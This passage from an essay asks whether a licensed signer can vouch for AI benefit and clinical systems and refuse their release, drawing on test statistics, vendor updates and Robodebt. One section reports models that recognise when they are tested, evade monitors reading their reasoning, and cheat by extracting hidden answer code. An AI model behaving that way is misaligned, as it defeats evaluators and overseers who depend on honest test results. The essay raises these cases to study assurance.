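The consultation asks whether experienced people without a professional registration should be able to become CSOs, either after extra training or under a registered professional's supervision. This is close to the question of whether an engineer who signs needs a licence. A software safety engineer might find more faults than a nurse with 12 hours of training, but would have no registration to lose. Oskrochi and colleagues would keep the role for clinicians but train and assess them better, and match the officer's experience to the complexity of the product. They say a good CSO needs to understand the technology, know how clinical work is really done, and have the confidence to challenge senior managers, which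 inexperienced officers find hard.

The follow-up study also calls for enforcement by the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals. Flashman, chief digital officer at Patient Safety Learning, thinks the standards are the right instrument but that organisations have turned them into procurement paperwork. He wants CSOs to have more time, authority and protection. The consultation lists protected time as one kind of support CSOs might need, and asks in general terms how to strengthen oversight. None of its 41 questions asks directly whether a CSO should be able to stop a release.

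## Can one person vouch for an AI system, and refuse to release it?

For a signature to be meaningful, the signer must know enough about the system to vouch for it and be able to keep it out of use if the evidence is poor. An officer who approves a safety report but can't stop the release meets only one of these conditions. The first condition is hard to meet with a trained model. The second depends largely on the signer's employer, which usually wants the system released.

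### A beam and a trained model

An engineer can calculate how a steel beam will behave before anyone makes it. If the beam rests on a support at each end and carries an even load, the greatest bending moment is wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L is the span. A load of 10 kilonewtons per metre over 6 metres gives 45 kilonewton-metres. Dividing by the section modulus, which depends on the shape of the beam's cross-section and is 500 cubic centimetres here, gives a stress of 90 megapascals. Common structural steel starts to bend permanently at about 275 megapascals, roughly three times that stress. Doubling the span would raise the stress to 360 megapascals, and the beam would bend permanently.

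No accepted theory does the same for a trained model. Even with a full copy of the model, a signer would have to run it on a claim to learn what it decides. A beam that is safe at 6 metres is also safe at 5.9, but a model that handles one claim correctly may get a very similar one wrong. Most of what anyone knows about a model therefore comes from tests.

This contrast is easy to overstate. Engineers also rely on tests, such as soil tests, and the Hyatt Regency walkways fell partly because nobody did the calculation. Many decision systems aren't trained models, either. MiDAS followed a logic tree, and anyone who read it could have seen what would happen to a claimant who didn't return the questionnaire.

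### The rule of three

Suppose the invented benefits agency tests its system on n claims and finds no serious error, such as a wrongful finding of fraud. If the true rate of serious errors is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that limit is roughly 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

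After 3,000 tests with no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate is 0.1%. The agency's system decides 85,000 claims a year, so it could still make up to 85 serious errors a year. The true number may be zero, but a system that makes 20 a year would pass all 3,000 tests about half the time. If the agency finds one serious error in the 3,000 tests, the upper limit rises to about 134 a year.

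More testing raises confidence slowly. To be 95% confident of less than one serious error a year, the agency would need 255,000 tests with no serious errors, which is three years' worth of automated decisions. If staff took 20 minutes to check each one, the work would occupy 61 reviewers for a year. The agency could save time by using old decisions as the correct answers, but its officials' past mistakes would then count as correct.

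The tests must also be independent. If the 3,000 claims are five near-copies each of 600 situations, the limit could be closer to 3/600, or 425 errors a year. A signer can find faults sooner by testing the claims most likely to go wrong, such as those from people with irregular work. But these tests don't give an error rate for claims in general, so a careful signer would want a random sample too.

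### When the tests stop applying

The rule of three applies only to claims like those in the test. Perhaps only 30 of the 3,000 test claims came from people who deliver food through an app. For their claims, the upper limit on the rate of serious errors is about 10%. If a recession brings in 8,500 such claims next year, up to 850 could end in a serious error, even though nobody has changed the software.

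Vendors change their software, sometimes without renaming it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a safety report on an October update to two models that kept their names. Only about two weeks earlier, OpenAI had added information on both models to a previous report. OpenAI announced the October update, but an agency can't count on every vendor to do so.

The vendor's evidence changes too. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. By the end of the month, it had corrected the model's scores on a health test it had set up wrongly and updated some of its alignment tests. The card also warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than those OpenAI tested at launch. A signer should therefore keep a dated copy of the evidence and record the exact model version it describes.

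Repeating the full test after every update would take about 1,000 hours. It would be faster to run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 claims and check only the ones they decide differently, which would take about 13 hours if there were 40. This comparison won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, and even if no decision changes among the 3,000 claims, up to 85 decisions a year could still change in use.

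Under the deployment checklist, the approval ends if the vendor replaces the model, unless the change falls within limits the signer approved in advance, as under a change control plan. The contract would have to require the vendor to give notice and keep the old version available until the signer finished reviewing the new one. An urgent security fix can't wait that long, so the agency could install it at once under a temporary approval and send more claims to reviewers in the meantime.

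Some language models also show signs of recognising when someone is testing them. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, 3,000 clean results may be weak evidence of how it treats real claimants. OpenAI acknowledged in September that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

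Models can also cheat on tests. The research organisation METR (2026) tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handled software tasks, and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Similarly, if a benefits agency tested a model on an old claim and left the final decision in the notes, the model could copy that decision.

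Realistic tests reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of work inside an AI company that four models could not reliably tell from real use. Their successors may be better at it. An easier option for an agency is to let the system process live claims for two weeks without acting on its decisions, while officials decide the same claims separately. The model then receives exactly what it would in real use, so little could reveal that it is being tested. A simple scoring model doesn't raise this difficulty.

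### What a signer could honestly sign

Supporters of a signature can reply that the signer doesn't need to predict every output. An engineer can approve a bridge without predicting every crack, and the bridge may have a posted weight limit. The signer of an AI system could state how the agency tested a particular version, which claims it may decide, how high its error rate could still be given the test results, and who takes over when it abstains or a claimant objects. One person could know all of this, and somebody could later show if it was false.

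The reply is a good one, but it relies heavily on the escalation path. Suppose the system does make 85 wrongful fraud findings in a year. If 60 of the people dispute them and reviewers correct 50, 35 people still have to pay penalties for something they didn't do. The signer can vouch that this estimate is honest. The legislature or the head of the agency should decide whether 35 is acceptable, and an engineer's signature shouldn't be used to settle that quietly.

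### Blame without control

A signer who knows about a problem but can't stop the release may just be the person who takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this arrangement after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the system's reputation.

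Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also ignored a recurring blockage in the filters. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident primarily to human error in a front-page headline.

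The operators did make the accident worse, so they deserved some of the blame, but others did too. A signer would in some ways be more exposed than the operators were, because the law would name the signer in advance. If the director sets the launch date, the vendor withholds its test results and the signer has a week to read the file, the signer becomes the agency's crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

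### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government ran a debt recovery scheme now known as Robodebt. The Department of Human Services took each benefit recipient's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported. Anyone who couldn't disprove the difference received a demand for repayment.

Suppose a worker earned $26,000 in half a year, at $2,000 a fortnight, then truthfully reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Averaged over the year, that is $1,000 a fortnight, so the system would calculate $13,000 in undeclared earnings. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. It agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

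A signer could have known that the method was unreliable without running any tests, because the arithmetic is simple and many people on benefits have irregular work. It was harder to know that the method was unlawful. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, received legal advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the Australian law magazine LSJ. But a branch of the other department designed the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes that branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law and its failure to involve its own department's lawyers properly.

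A signer could have told several people, but others raised the alarm without effect. In January 2015, a policy official drafted an email saying that current legislation did not support the proposal, but the wording was later softened, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. A year later, the compliance officer Colleen Taylor wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act". She retired in 2017 after her warnings went unheeded, The Canberra Times reports.

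Outside checks also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was lawful. The anti-corruption commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official in the policy department, had intentionally misled him. The consultancy PwC had a contract to write a report on the scheme, and the department paid in full but never received the final version. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department at the time of the contract, had told PwC not to provide it. PwC later produced no document recording such an instruction, and the anti-corruption commission found that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

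Robodebt was signed off, but the signatures gave false comfort because they were based on false information. Department heads signed the submissions that went to a cabinet committee, and a checklist asked whether a proposal needed legislation. The committee approved Robodebt in March 2015 as one of 51 proposals from the same portfolio, and ministers mostly read summaries and relied on the departments' assurances. Another official, Mark Withnell, had told the policy department that the scheme would not use averaging.

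An engineer who refused to sign would also have been holding up a scheme expected to save about $1 billion. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had put unreasonable pressure on staff to deliver the scheme on time. Unless the law required the signature, the department would probably have gone ahead without it. The commission thinks independent legal advice would very likely have stopped cabinet from approving the scheme, at least without a change in the law. It suggests attaching an independent lawyer's written opinion to any such proposal, which would be a sign-off by a different profession.

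The lawyers' record suggests that a licence may not be enough to make someone resist pressure. Law is a regulated profession, yet the royal commission found that the policy department's 2017 legal advice was wrong and had been influenced by pressure on the lawyer who gave it. Lawyers Weekly reports that the commission also criticised a hierarchical culture that compromised in-house lawyers. In August 2018, the policy department received outside legal advice and didn't pass it on. The commission thought this advice should have prompted the other department to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, earlier than it did. That consultation, in 2019, ended the averaging.

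### What happened to the officials

According to Canberra Daily, the royal commission referred people to several bodies, including the federal police and the anti-corruption commission, in a chapter that stayed sealed until 2026. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reported first, and found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that Campbell committed 12 of the breaches, which included failing to make sure the department sought legal advice and creating a culture that kept people from raising problems.

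The public service could not punish Campbell or her successor as department head, Renée Leon, because both had left. According to ACOSS, a welfare advocacy organisation, they have to disclose the findings only if they seek government work.

The anti-corruption commission at first decided not to investigate the six people referred to it. It reopened the referrals after its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest. In March 2026, eleven years after cabinet approved the scheme, it found that Withnell and Wilson, who had both retired, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four, including Campbell and the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services in 2015. It referred nobody for prosecution, because the law doesn't allow prosecutors to use key admissions that witnesses made in the commission's hearings.

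This history doesn't fit the moral crumple zone very well, since the findings were mainly against senior people, not staff like Taylor. It does give supporters of licensing a good argument, because a board can revoke a licence wherever its holder works, while an employer can't punish someone who has left. But losing a licence would matter little to someone who has retired, and none of the people who made the main decisions was a licensed engineer.

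### What would make a refusal hold

The law would first have to bar the agency from releasing the system without the signature. Otherwise the signer is only giving advice, as Geskey was in Michigan. Someone should probably be able to overrule the signer, because a signer can be wrong and a delay can leave people without benefits. The head of the agency could do this in writing, with published reasons, and would then answer for the result. In Australia, such a document would have disclosed the averaging to people who had been told it would not happen.

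The signer needs protection from dismissal, but an employer can also apply pressure by leaving the signer out of meetings, holding back a promotion or giving the job to somebody more agreeable. A law could require the agency to send a copy of every refusal to a regulator and to let someone outside the product team decide the signer's pay and promotion. The signer could still join the project at the start, as responsible charge requires, without answering to the person who sets the launch date.

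The signer also needs the vendor's evidence, and even expert testers get it on the vendor's terms. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw written reasoning and to a second version of the model without some of its usual restraints. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published. A benefits agency has less expertise and may have less to bargain with. Its best chance to get the evidence is before it signs the purchase contract, when it can demand test results, version histories and reports of failures elsewhere. If the vendor won't supply them, the signer has a good reason to refuse to approve the system.

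A duty to report makes refusal easier in one respect, because an engineer can say "I have no choice" to an impatient director. NSPE's code of ethics already requires engineers to notify their employer and any other appropriate authority if someone overrules their judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property. A claims system would need a wider rule that also covered financial harm. The authority would need the power to pause the system. It would also need the power to see the original documents, since the Australian Ombudsman relied on what officials chose to tell him.

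### Protections for people who report

Current whistleblower laws mostly protect AI staff who report a danger, not those who refuse to approve a release. The best known is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It bars developers of the most capable models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the authorities or to a manager who can act on the report. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The largest developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports.

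These protections cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. They wouldn't protect an engineer who thinks a benefits agency has too few reviewers. Illinois's new law also concerns large developers. The EU's AI Act is broader, because it extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act at companies of any size. Under the directive, an employer that punishes someone after a report must prove it had another reason. But the Act's duties for benefit and credit systems haven't taken effect, so there are few breaches of them to report yet.

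General employment law gives signers some protection. California forbids employers, including public ones, to retaliate against workers who refuse to take part in illegal activity. Michigan protects employees who report suspected violations to a public body, but they have only 90 days to sue. Neither rule clearly covers a signer who refuses to approve a system they think is lawful but badly tested. Poor testing may be the most common reason for refusing, and a sign-off law would have to protect those refusals expressly.

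Protection also doesn't make anyone listen. Australia had a law for public servants who reported wrongdoing before Robodebt began.

### Who pays when the system is wrong

A signer who was liable for all the harm a claims system caused could not pay the damages. The MiDAS settlement was $20 million. Insurance could cover some of this, but an insurer might exclude claims about trained models or charge so much that few people would take the job. The risk would also push signers towards the defensive caution that Frakes and Gruber found among doctors. Dividing liability according to what each party controls makes more sense.

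| What went wrong | Who should bear the cost | Consequence for the signer |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor changed the model without notice | Manufacturer | None, if the signer had a working check on versions |
| The vendor supplied false test results | Manufacturer | None, unless the figures were plainly wrong |
| The agency cut its reviewers after release | Deployer | None, unless the signer knew and stayed silent |
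| The director overruled a refusal | Deployer | None |
| The signer approved the file without reading it | Deployer, as the employer | Discipline, up to losing the right to sign |
| The signer knowingly certified something false | Deployer, with a right to recover from the signer | Personal liability and possible prosecution |

Claimants shouldn't have to work out which row applies to them. The agency could pay them in full and then recover the manufacturer's share, since it has the contract and the records. But vendors often cap their liability by contract, so an agency that accepts a low cap will pay for the vendor's mistakes, which gives it a reason to negotiate a higher one.

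Product liability law won't help with most benefit claims. The EU's revised directive, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation without proving negligence. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. A patient harmed by a delay that a faulty triage system caused could use it against the manufacturer, but a worker wrongly told they owe a debt generally could not.

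If signers are spared most damages, a careless signer would lose little money, so discipline has to deter carelessness instead. In Michigan and Australia, discipline came late or not at all. Yearly checks on a sample of signers' files could bring it sooner, but the people able to do them are the same people agencies would be trying to hire as signers.
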